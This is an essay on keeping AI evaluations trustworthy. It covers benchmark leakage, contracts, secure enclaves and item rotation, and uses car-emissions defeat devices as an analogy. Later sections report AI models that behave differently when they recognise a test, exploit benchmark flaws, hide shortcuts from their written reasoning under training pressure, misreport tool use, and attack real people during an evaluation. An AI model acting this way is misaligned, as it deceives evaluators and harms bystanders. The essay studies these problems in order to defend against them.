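The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle tests for AI, has moved further in that direction. In its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The private puzzles were of the same general kind as the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, explains how a developer can exploit that similarity. A model generates millions of similar puzzles, software checks the solutions, and the developer trains on the correct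 ones.

The paper also reports a sign that models had at least seen a lot of ARC material. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

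ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games deliberately use mechanics that barely overlap with those of the public games, so practising on the public ones should help less.

A lower score on the private games may, however, reflect harder games instead of overfitting, and it is unclear which set is harder. The paper describes the public games as easier, and in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder.

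An auditor can avoid this dilemma by building the official set in two parts. The first is drawn at random from the same pool as the practice items, so a lower score on it than on the practice items suggests that the model memorised some of them. The second is written by different people in other formats, to test whether the skill extends beyond the style of the practice set. Only the second part needs reference models to correct for differences in difficulty.

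### Deciding how large a gap to tolerate

ARC Prize uses the gap between public and semi-private scores as an entry rule for outside submissions. In 2024 it considered a result overfitted if the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists three leading entries on ARC-AGI-1:

| Entry | Public score (400 tasks) | Semi-private score (100 tasks) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
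| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 points |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 points |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 point |

The entry with the highest public score came second on the semi-private tasks, and the gap between its two scores broke the 10-point rule. Part of that gap may come from a difference in difficulty, since ARC Prize now describes the public tasks as easier.

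For ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are more closely matched, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the gap between the public and semi-private scores is at most 3 points. That limit is probably too strict for sets of this size. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the test has 120 public evaluation tasks and 120 semi-private ones. If a solver has a 50% chance on every task, the gap has a standard error of about 6.5 points from chance alone, so an honest entry would break the rule nearly two times in three. A solver with a 95% chance on every task would break it about 29% of the time. Matching the tasks for difficulty reduces this variation, but a 3-point limit would make sense only if matching removed most of it. A better rule would set the limit at about two standard errors, after correcting for any known difference in difficulty.

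### Running the official set where the developer can't read it

Whether a developer can read a test depends mostly on whose computers run it. In a road map dated 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers submit models and data providers submit unpublished datasets with a task to perform on them. NIST runs the models on this "blind" data in a sequestered environment, closed to both groups, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

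NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum devices, another 10,000 on variants in the human genome, and the third 3,000 on recognising public safety events. AITE has no separate practice set whose scores could be compared with the official ones. It launched with results from a single example model, and its evaluation period is scheduled to start in August 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

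AITE protects the data from developers in general, but a company could supply a dataset and also submit a model. NIST should then leave that dataset out of the company's score. Developers also have to trust NIST with their models, which it promises to protect as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

ARC Prize's competition uses a similar arrangement for its fully private tasks. Entrants submit software, which runs without internet access on four Nvidia L4 chips for at most 12 hours. That hardware can run an open model with 27 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are far too big for it, and their developers wouldn't hand them over anyway.

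To test those models, an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers. ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses for this "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. ARC Prize never sends the answers, but a developer that kept the tasks could solve them itself. Safety tests are even more exposed because anyone who has the prompts doesn't need to work out the answers. The right response to a harmful request is normally a refusal.

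### What a contract has to cover

ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention. If a company breaks its rules, ARC Prize can remove the company's results, announce the removal, and ban the company permanently. MLCommons also threatens a permanent ban. Its rules discourage any technique likely to raise the score without a matching gain in safety, which is nearly the definition of test-specific tuning. For example, they prohibit developers from identifying the topics in the hazard categories and training their models to refuse to discuss them.

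A promise not to train on test items doesn't rule out filters or look-alike training tasks, so a good contract would forbid the developer to:

- read the items, or keep them after the run ends;
- train on them, or use them to write similar tasks;
- use the results to choose between versions of a model before the official score;
- pass them to contractors or affiliates.

The contract should also cover the copies a company keeps for security. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms, and that some other evaluators withheld private prompts. A developer has good reasons to keep records that could help it catch misuse, but an evaluator needs the developer's consent to be exempt. By November 2026, ARC Prize was publishing scores for a later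 model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Even a strong contract is hard to enforce because the auditor can't see inside the developer's systems, but the auditor can look for the effects of a breach. Before the first run, it could randomly choose half of the hidden items to send to the developer's servers and hold back the rest. If a later version of the model does much better on the half that was sent, either those items leaked or, by an unlikely chance, the split put much easier items in that half.

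### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could remove much of the need for trust. It is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its test, both encrypted, and only the agreed results come out.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the steps. Each side put its secret material on its own server, along with a made-up substitute of the same form. A researcher used the substitutes to write the test code, and both sides read and approved it. The enclave's hardware then produced a signed record of the software it was running, so each side could check that nobody had changed it. After the run, the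 enclave delivered the results, erased what remained and shut down.

The pilot used OpenAI's old GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's test, so no real secrets were at risk. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues expect the enclave itself to slow computation by less than 5%.

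The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint test without exchanging their files, but weak evidence about frontier models. A large model needs many chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model. The pilot also let the researcher see the model's architecture, which a commercial developer probably wouldn't accept. If a product includes safety filters outside the model, the enclave would have to include them too, or the evaluator would be testing something that customers don't use.

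Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever verifies the signed record. They have to read the test code carefully, since it could expose the prompts by printing them alongside the results. The US institute CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026 to develop such methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

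### Limiting attempts and choosing what to reveal

Scores on secret test items still leak information about those items, which is why leaderboards use rules such as the Ladder. ARC Prize tells providers that its evaluations are not a development tool and not to expect repeated rounds of feedback. MLCommons keeps its grader secret because a developer could otherwise build it into a product and block every answer it would mark as unsafe. But a checklist in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues shows that MLCommons had not tightly limited the number of evaluations for version 1.0.

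An auditor who wants to show the developer some failures has to choose them carefully, because revealing and replacing every failed prompt lowers the model's failure rate on the next test even without any tuning or leak. Suppose a model fails 25 of 500 prompts, or 5%, and the auditor reveals those 25 and writes 25 new ones. The model has already passed the other 475. If the auditor retests the unchanged model, it will pass nearly all of the 475 and fail one or two of the new prompts, so its failure rate will drop to about 0.3%.

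To avoid this, the auditor can pick 50 of the 500 prompts at random before the run, reveal only the failures among those 50, and retire all 50 whether or not the model passed them. The remaining 450 are still a fair sample. The developer will see only two or three failures, so the auditor might also describe the other failures in general terms, such as "most involved requests framed as fiction". A developer that needs more examples can use the practice set to look for them.

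### Retiring items on a schedule

ARC Prize deals with gradual leakage by releasing a new version of its test roughly once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models score close to 100% on both sets, so this sign is least useful for the strongest models.

ARC-AGI-3 was useful as a test of the best models for less than a year. When it launched in March 2026, the highest score was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the record as 30.2% on 24 July. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

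A leak at one company could not explain all three companies' results. They could all have trained on similar games, though, and the scores don't show how much that contributed. Real improvement in the models probably explains much of the results. The test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, so its items need replacing even if none of them leaked.

The public games stopped being a useful test sooner. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on all 25 in July, and warns that the games may have been in the newer models' training data. ARC Prize never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people made.

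Other benchmarks replace items more often. LiveBench asks questions with objectively correct answers in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. *LiveBench*, a guide to running the test, describes a complete refresh every six months, with a delay before the newest questions become public. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page notes that the tasks are fixed within each release, so models tested on the same release can be compared fairly. The page does not compare scores on old and new questions. To interpret a LiveBench score, readers need to know which release it came from and whether that release was already public when the developer trained the model.

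LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming contests, records when each problem was published, so an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. Scores dropped on these later problems, which seemed to show that models had memorised some of the older ones. But *Test of Time* (2026) found that the drop disappeared for the same models when a language model rewrote the questions. Rewriting may stop a model from recognising text it has memorised. A model could have seen the older problems even if its scores don't drop on later ones.

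A test that relies on problem dates also needs a steady supply of new problems. As of 10 July 2026, the latest public version of LiveCodeBench's main problem set was the sixth, according to systems-analysis.ru. If a developer trains a model after the newest problem appeared, none of the benchmark's problems are certain to be new to that model.

### Keeping old and new scores comparable

When a test changes, evaluators need to separate changes in the models from changes in the test's difficulty. School examiners include some of the same questions in both versions, because pupils who sat both would learn from the first. AI evaluators can also give both versions to a frozen reference model, as in the comparison of seen and unseen items, because taking the first version doesn't change the model.

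Suppose an auditor keeps an old open-weight model on its own machines. The model fails 12% of version 1 of a test and 15% of version 2, so version 2 is harder. A developer's new model then fails 6% of version 2. Odds, meaning failures divided by passes, give a better estimate of the new model's failure rate on version 1 than subtracting three points. Subtraction would correct too much, because a model that rarely fails has less room to improve. The old model's odds of failure are 0.136 on version 1 and 0.176 on version 2, which is 1.29 times as high. The new model's odds on version 2 are 0.064. Dividing by 1.29 gives 0.049, or a failure rate of about 4.7% on version 1.

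This estimate is rough. If the versions have 500 prompts each and none in common, the three-point difference in difficulty has a margin of error of about four points. Sharing 150 prompts between the versions reduces the margin to about 3.5 points, and sharing 250 reduces it to three. Adding reference models helps only partly, since they are all tested on the same prompts. When a buyer wants to compare two models and both still exist, the auditor should skip the linking and run both on the new version.

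Shared prompts are also risky because they are the oldest and most exposed in the test. Suppose last year's models failed the shared prompts as often as the rest, but this year a model fails 1% of the shared prompts and 6% of the new ones. An auditor relying only on the shared prompts would conclude that the new ones are much harder, and that the model would have failed just 1% of last year's test. But the developer may have patched the model's failures on the shared prompts. Running the frozen model on both groups can show which explanation is right. If it fails both equally often, they are equally hard, and the new model's gap comes from exposure.

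Except for the top grade, AILuminate grades a model by dividing its failure rate by that of a reference, which MLCommons takes from the two safest small open models. If new prompts are harder, both failure rates rise, and the ratio changes less than either rate. But the reference will probably improve over time. A model that fails 3% of prompts gets "Good" when the reference also fails 3%, but "Poor" if the reference improves to 1%. The grade therefore shows how a model compares with others available at the time, but not whether the model has become more or less safe.

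MLCommons also requires anyone who publishes a result from a retired version to label it obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A certificate based on a retired test should also lapse automatically.

### Finding errors in secret items

Keeping more of a test secret means fewer people can find its mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Only 12 of the remaining problems are public, so outside mathematicians could not have found most of the errors.

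Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the version with the errors corrected, although the rankings were similar. The similar rankings are reassuring for someone choosing between models, but someone using the old scores to decide whether AI had crossed a threshold in mathematical ability would have underestimated every model. In a safety test, faulty items could instead make a model look safer than it is, if the grader accepts harmful answers as safe.

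Evaluators can find many such errors without publishing the test. They can pay a second expert to solve each problem without seeing the official answer. They can also look for items on which several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, since the answer key may be wrong. Evaluators who rotate their tests can also publish retired items for outsiders to check. If an evaluator retired 125 items at random and outsiders find errors in 10 of them, then about 8% of the current items are probably faulty too, give or take five percentage points.

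For some subjects, a test doesn't need secret answers. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them yet, and the automatic checking leaves little room for disputes about marking. GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, solved 3%, or about two of the 68. Each problem stops being useful once somebody publishes a solution, and there is no equivalent of Lean for judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

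### A rotation budget

An auditor can estimate the yearly cost of new items from four numbers: the items in each official test (n), the share it replaces after each round (f), the rounds per year (R) and the price of an item (c).

yearly cost = n × f × R × c

The size of the test depends on the precision its readers need. For a failure rate p and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence,

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

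If the auditor expects a failure rate of about 5% and wants a margin of error of two percentage points, it needs 456 prompts, so 500 is a sensible size. A margin of one point would take about 1,800 prompts and multiply every cost below by nearly four.

How many prompts to replace depends on how exposed they are. If a share s of the prompts has leaked and the developer has patched all of those, a true failure rate of p will be measured as (1 − s) × p. With half the prompts leaked, a true rate of 5% is measured as 2.5%. An auditor should therefore replace all 500 prompts each time if it sends them to a developer with no limits on storing them.

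If the developer has agreed not to keep the prompts, the auditor might replace the oldest quarter after each round. Each prompt is then used for four rounds, and 125 of the 500 are always new. The new prompts also help the auditor check whether the developer is honoring the agreement. If the developer had secretly cut failures on old prompts from 5% to 1%, comparing failure rates on old and new prompts would probably reveal it, but a cut to 3% would usually go unnoticed.

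An auditor that runs the model on its own machines or in a trustworthy enclave may need to replace only the 50 prompts it chose for feedback. With four rounds a year, the three policies require 2,000, 500 and 200 new prompts.

| Price per usable item | Replace all 500 each round | Replace 125 | Replace 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $40,000 a year | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| $200 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
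| $2,000 | $4 million | $1 million | $400,000 |

The $20 price is an assumed cost for writing and checking a short harmful prompt. The higher prices match what Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted for training tasks with automatic graders. Some items cost even more. Each of FrontierMath's hardest problems came out of a research project lasting several weeks, according to Digital Applied (2026). If three weeks of a mathematician's time cost $6,000 per problem, replacing all 43 problems would cost about $258,000. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and had ten members of the public try each game.

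The table leaves out the initial pool. Official, practice and reserve sets of 500 prompts each would add $30,000 at the lowest price and $3 million at the highest. The table also leaves out the cost of running the models, which can be substantial. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts one run on the semi-private games at $26,000, or about $470 a game, although the foundation's current policy limits each run to $10,000.

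For cheap prompts, the simplest policy is to replace them all, since the $40,000 a year this costs is probably less than the cost of the legal and engineering work needed to keep old prompts secret. If each item costs $2,000, running the test securely could save $3.6 million a year, which would cover a lot of hardware and legal work.

Several developers can also share the cost. If ten of them take the same test in the same week, a $400,000 set of items costs each one $40,000, and none has time to learn from another's results. An auditor that tests each model whenever its developer is ready must either write more items or give later developers a test that others have already seen.

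## Testing under conditions the developer cannot predict

New questions are little help if the product can recognise the test itself. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of harmful requests when it picks up signs of a test, and on 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of an auditor's prompts as tests, its failure rate on them will be

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

If the chatbot mistakes only 5% of customers' harmful requests for tests, it will fail on 9.6% of all their harmful requests. If the auditor writes 500 new prompts in the same style, the chatbot will again fail on about 2.8%, because it recognises those as tests too. A comparison of seen and unseen items would find no gap.

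The fullest evidence on this problem comes from cars. Regulators relied on a published laboratory test for decades, and others later measured how the same car models performed on the road.

### How carmakers tuned cars to a laboratory cycle

Until 2017, official fuel consumption figures for new cars in the EU came from the New European Driving Cycle. A driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The car covered 11 kilometres, stood still for about a quarter of the time and took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. Testers calculated fuel use from the carbon in the exhaust. The rollers had to imitate the drag of air and tyres, which the carmaker measured beforehand by letting a car coast on a test track.

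Because the test cycle never changed, engineers could tune the engine and gearbox to its gentle accelerations. They could use a light version of the car with hard tyres for the coasting test, and start the laboratory test with a full battery so that the engine didn't have to charge it. The rules let manufacturers declare a carbon dioxide figure up to about 4% below the measured one. Systems that switch the engine off when the car stops saved more fuel in the test than on the road, because the car was stationary for so much of the cycle. Most of this was lawful, though some practices relied on gaps in the rules.

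The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, tracked the result in its series *From Laboratory to Road*. The series compared official figures with fuel records from private drivers, leasing companies and car magazines, eventually for more than a million cars.

| Cars from | Official test | Road fuel use above the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old cycle | 8% |
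| 2011 | Old cycle | about 25% |
| 2015 | Old cycle | 42% |
| 2017 | Old cycle | 39% |
| 2018, Germany only | New cycle | 8% |
| 2022, Germany only | New cycle | 14% |

Individual driving styles can't explain the trend, since drivers would have had to become far more wasteful in 14 years. The gap is also large enough to change how well the EU's climate policy for cars appears to have worked. Official emissions of the average new car fell 30%, from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001 to about 119 in 2017. Adding the ICCT's gap to each figure gives about 184 and 165 grams on the road, a fall of only 10%. On this rough estimate, more than 60% of the apparent improvement was score inflation.

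In September 2017, the EU began replacing the cycle with a longer, faster one that has stricter rules on preparing the car. The gap shrank immediately and then started to grow again.

Official road data show a larger gap between actual and official fuel use than the ICCT's German series does. New cars in the EU must now carry a meter that records their fuel use. In March 2024 the European Commission published results for about 600,000 cars first registered in 2021. Petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel than their official figures, and diesels used 18.1% more. The German series relies on drivers who choose to log their fuel, and they may drive more economically than most.

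Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, mainly because the test assumed that owners charge the battery far more often than they do. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated from later official data that those registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times their official figure. The EU has since changed the assumption, starting with new types of car in 2025.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

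A *defeat device* is hardware or software that detects an official test and changes the product's behaviour during it. Volkswagen installed defeat devices in about 11 million diesel cars so that, during tests, they would emit less nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

The ICCT helped to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by accident. American limits on nitrogen oxides were stricter than Europe's, and the group wanted to show European regulators that diesels could meet them on the road. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. They drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

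Their May 2014 report found that the Passat emitted five to 20 times the American limit on the road, depending on the route. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route. Both Volkswagens had passed roller tests in a California government laboratory, so broken exhaust systems were an unlikely explanation.

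Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled the American cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions on the road. It then ran a laboratory cycle that repeated one part of the official test over and over, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the cycle went on. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted this, and the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. In September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

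According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Moritz Contag and colleagues later analysed the code in *How They Did It* (2017) and found that it compared the distance travelled since the car started with the distances expected in known test cycles. If the car no longer matched any of them, the software left its test setting and cleaned the exhaust less. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

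Most other carmakers' diesels also did badly on the road. In 2016, Britain's transport department tested 37 popular models. Those built to the newest standard emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, but the department found no other company using Volkswagen's method. Many models cleaned their exhaust less in cool weather, which their makers said protected the engine. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that one such program was a defeat device and that the law would rarely allow it. The program worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C, a range that included the laboratory test's 20 to 30 °C. Rule-makers therefore have to define the line between lawful tuning and fraud.

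### Which case rehearsed AI systems resemble

Most of the AI practices described so far resemble tuning a car to a known test cycle. A developer that buys look-alike tasks, or picks the version that scores best with Arena's voters, is adapting its product to a test whose form it knows. The result is still partly informative, just as cars' emissions on the road did fall by about 10% while official emissions fell by 30%. Readers can allow for some inflation in the result, and the evaluator can change the test.

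Some practices come closer to a defeat device. A filter that recognises the 50 prompts from a preview and blocks only those would change the system's behaviour in the test but not in ordinary use. Meta showed Arena's voters a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released, so no software had to detect the test. A result obtained in either way is almost no evidence of how the released system behaves under other conditions.

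Engineers had to write Volkswagen's test-detecting software, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, including papers about AI evaluations, and then reward them for good behaviour on tasks that often look artificial.

### On-road tests, surprise checks and cars in use

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to pass an emissions test in ordinary traffic, using portable instruments. The test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers town, country and motorway driving. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in this test, and later rules reduced the allowance. In 2019, the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesels approved under the new rules emitted 76% less nitrogen oxides in its own tests than earlier diesels built to the same laboratory limit.

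That is strong evidence that the road test worked, because the laboratory limit hadn't changed. Carmakers now had a reason to fit better exhaust treatment and keep it running. But the road test is still partly predictable. The rules set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker can tune a car to clean its exhaust less outside those ranges.

The EPA went further in September 2015, when it told all carmakers, a week after accusing Volkswagen, that it might test any car under any conditions a driver could reasonably meet. It did not publish the extra tests. In January 2017, after finding high emissions in these tests, it accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding emissions software in about 104,000 diesel pickups and sport utility vehicles. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022. This is only one case, but it suggests that testing under unpublished conditions can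 reveal what a standard test cycle misses.

Regulators also test cars that are already on sale or in use, which guards against a carefully prepared test car. Since September 2020, each EU country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it newly registered the year before, and at least a fifth of these checks must concern emissions. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year has to make only 70 checks, 14 of them on emissions. So few checks can still expose a defeat device, because every car of the model carries the same software, but they are much less useful for finding faults that affect one car in a thousand.

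### Air monitors on a published schedule

People can also adapt to the date of a test. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou studied American air monitors that measured particle pollution only one day in six, to save money. The EPA publishes the schedule in advance, and areas that exceed the limits face costly new rules.

Zou estimated pollution on the other five days using satellites, which measure how much sunlight airborne particles block across the whole country every day. Around the monitors, the air was about 1.6% dirtier on days when they were off. Weekly traffic patterns can't explain this, because a six-day schedule falls on every day of the week in turn. The gap was larger when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the limits. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests they helped coordinate the temporary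 reductions.

The average effect was small. If particle levels follow the satellite readings, an area that recorded exactly 12 micrograms per cubic metre on monitored days would have averaged about 12.2 over the year. That difference matters only to places close to a limit. Still, the satellite comparison is a good model for an auditor because it used an instrument that nobody on the ground was adjusting to and covered the days that the official monitors missed. Choosing the monitoring days at random and keeping them secret would cost little more than publishing them, though whoever changes the filters at each site could reveal the dates.

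Keeping the test date secret would help less in an AI audit of a frozen model than in the threat-led penetration tests of European banks. A frozen model cannot change before the test, but it may still recognise the test when it is run.

### Models that recognise evaluations

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Several recent measurements suggest that it is common in leading models, though the measurements differ in what they count.

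The UK AI Security Institute discusses the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure does not show whether the model was sure it was being tested or acted on the thought. It would also mean less if the model had the same thought in most of its ordinary work, so an evaluator needs both rates to know how well a model can tell tests from real use.

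Models don't always write down that they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites earlier UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Anyone who had only searched the transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" would have concluded that awareness was falling.

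Anthropic therefore also looks inside the model. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested affected the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Readers of a safety score most need to know whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, and by how much, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of either.

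One quick way to estimate the effect is to tell the model about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial setting that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, so it hadn't stopped cheating in every test.

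A larger OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's (2026) *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found almost the opposite pattern. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was for. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

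The two results may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour disclosed that there was a test and also hinted at what it measured. If models respond mainly to the test's objective, an evaluator has less reason to worry about a model that only suspects it is being tested than about one that knows what the evaluator wants. A developer that rehearses a model by training it on thousands of tasks in the style of a safety test may teach it what such tasks usually reward, and the model may then do well on new tasks with the same cues. Neither experiment trained a model in this way, so this mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated.

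A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. During a UK cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the episode. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation.

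Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. Only the first explanation would reassure a customer much, and the test score would be the same either way.

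### Training that changed what a model wrote about its shortcuts

Google has published a small example of how pressure on a visible sign of a behaviour can change the sign without fixing the behaviour. The company analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and looked for shortcuts, or ways of satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task properly.

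Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46.

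In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause. Google's run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The figures suggest that training on a model's reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning a fault without removing the fault, although the run didn't involve a rehearsal service and the figures don't show that the model recognised a test. A developer could hide a fault this way by accident after a practice audit. Suppose an evaluator tells Tamarisk that its chatbot often writes "this looks like a safety test" before it refuses. If Tamarisk trains the chatbot not to write that, the next report may show less evaluation awareness even if the chatbot recognises tests as well as ever.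 Tamarisk might sincerely believe it had fixed the problem, so an auditor who looks only for bad intentions will miss it, and a signed promise that the developer wrote no defeat device doesn't rule it out.

### Making the test harder to recognise

An evaluator can start by removing obvious cues that a task is a test. Tests often have neat instructions, invented company names and a single moral choice in an otherwise empty folder, whereas real users make typing errors, change their minds and send irrelevant files. The evaluator can use real code and ordinary correspondence instead, then ask a model to tell the test items from real requests. If the model does little better than chance, the cues it uses are probably gone, although another model might notice different ones.

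Making tests somewhat harder to recognize may not be enough. In the example at the start of this section, cutting recognition from 90% to 50% would raise the measured failure rate from 2.8% to 6%, still well below the 9.6% that customers experience. Connecting an agent test to the real internet to make it look real can also hurt people outside the test, as the UK institute found in July.

When an evaluator can't hide the test, it can measure how much the model's beliefs about the test affect the results. It could run each task with no stated purpose, with the true objective stated and with a false objective stated. Results that barely change suggest that the model's guesses about the test have little effect. If failures fall from 10% to 2% once the model knows the objective, the evaluator should publish both rates and not treat the lower one as a forecast. This method triples the number of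 runs. The comparison also can't show what a model does when it is already certain of the objective in all three versions.

### Sampling from real use

The fuel meters in European cars solve the problem of realism by measuring actual journeys, and AI developers can do something similar with conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that starts with real conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI deletes the old model's last reply, has a new model write a replacement, and grades the replacement. Because the users' messages are genuine, they contain few signs of a test. With this method, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as if it had searched for it, a behavior that OpenAI's existing tests were not checking for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of simulated deployment among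 its current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

The method is weaker for rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of harmful request, a sample of a million yields only about 100 such requests. If the model fails on 10% of those, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Agents are also harder to replay than chats. The new model may run a command that the old one didn't, and the evaluator then has to invent the computer's response, which can contain new cues.

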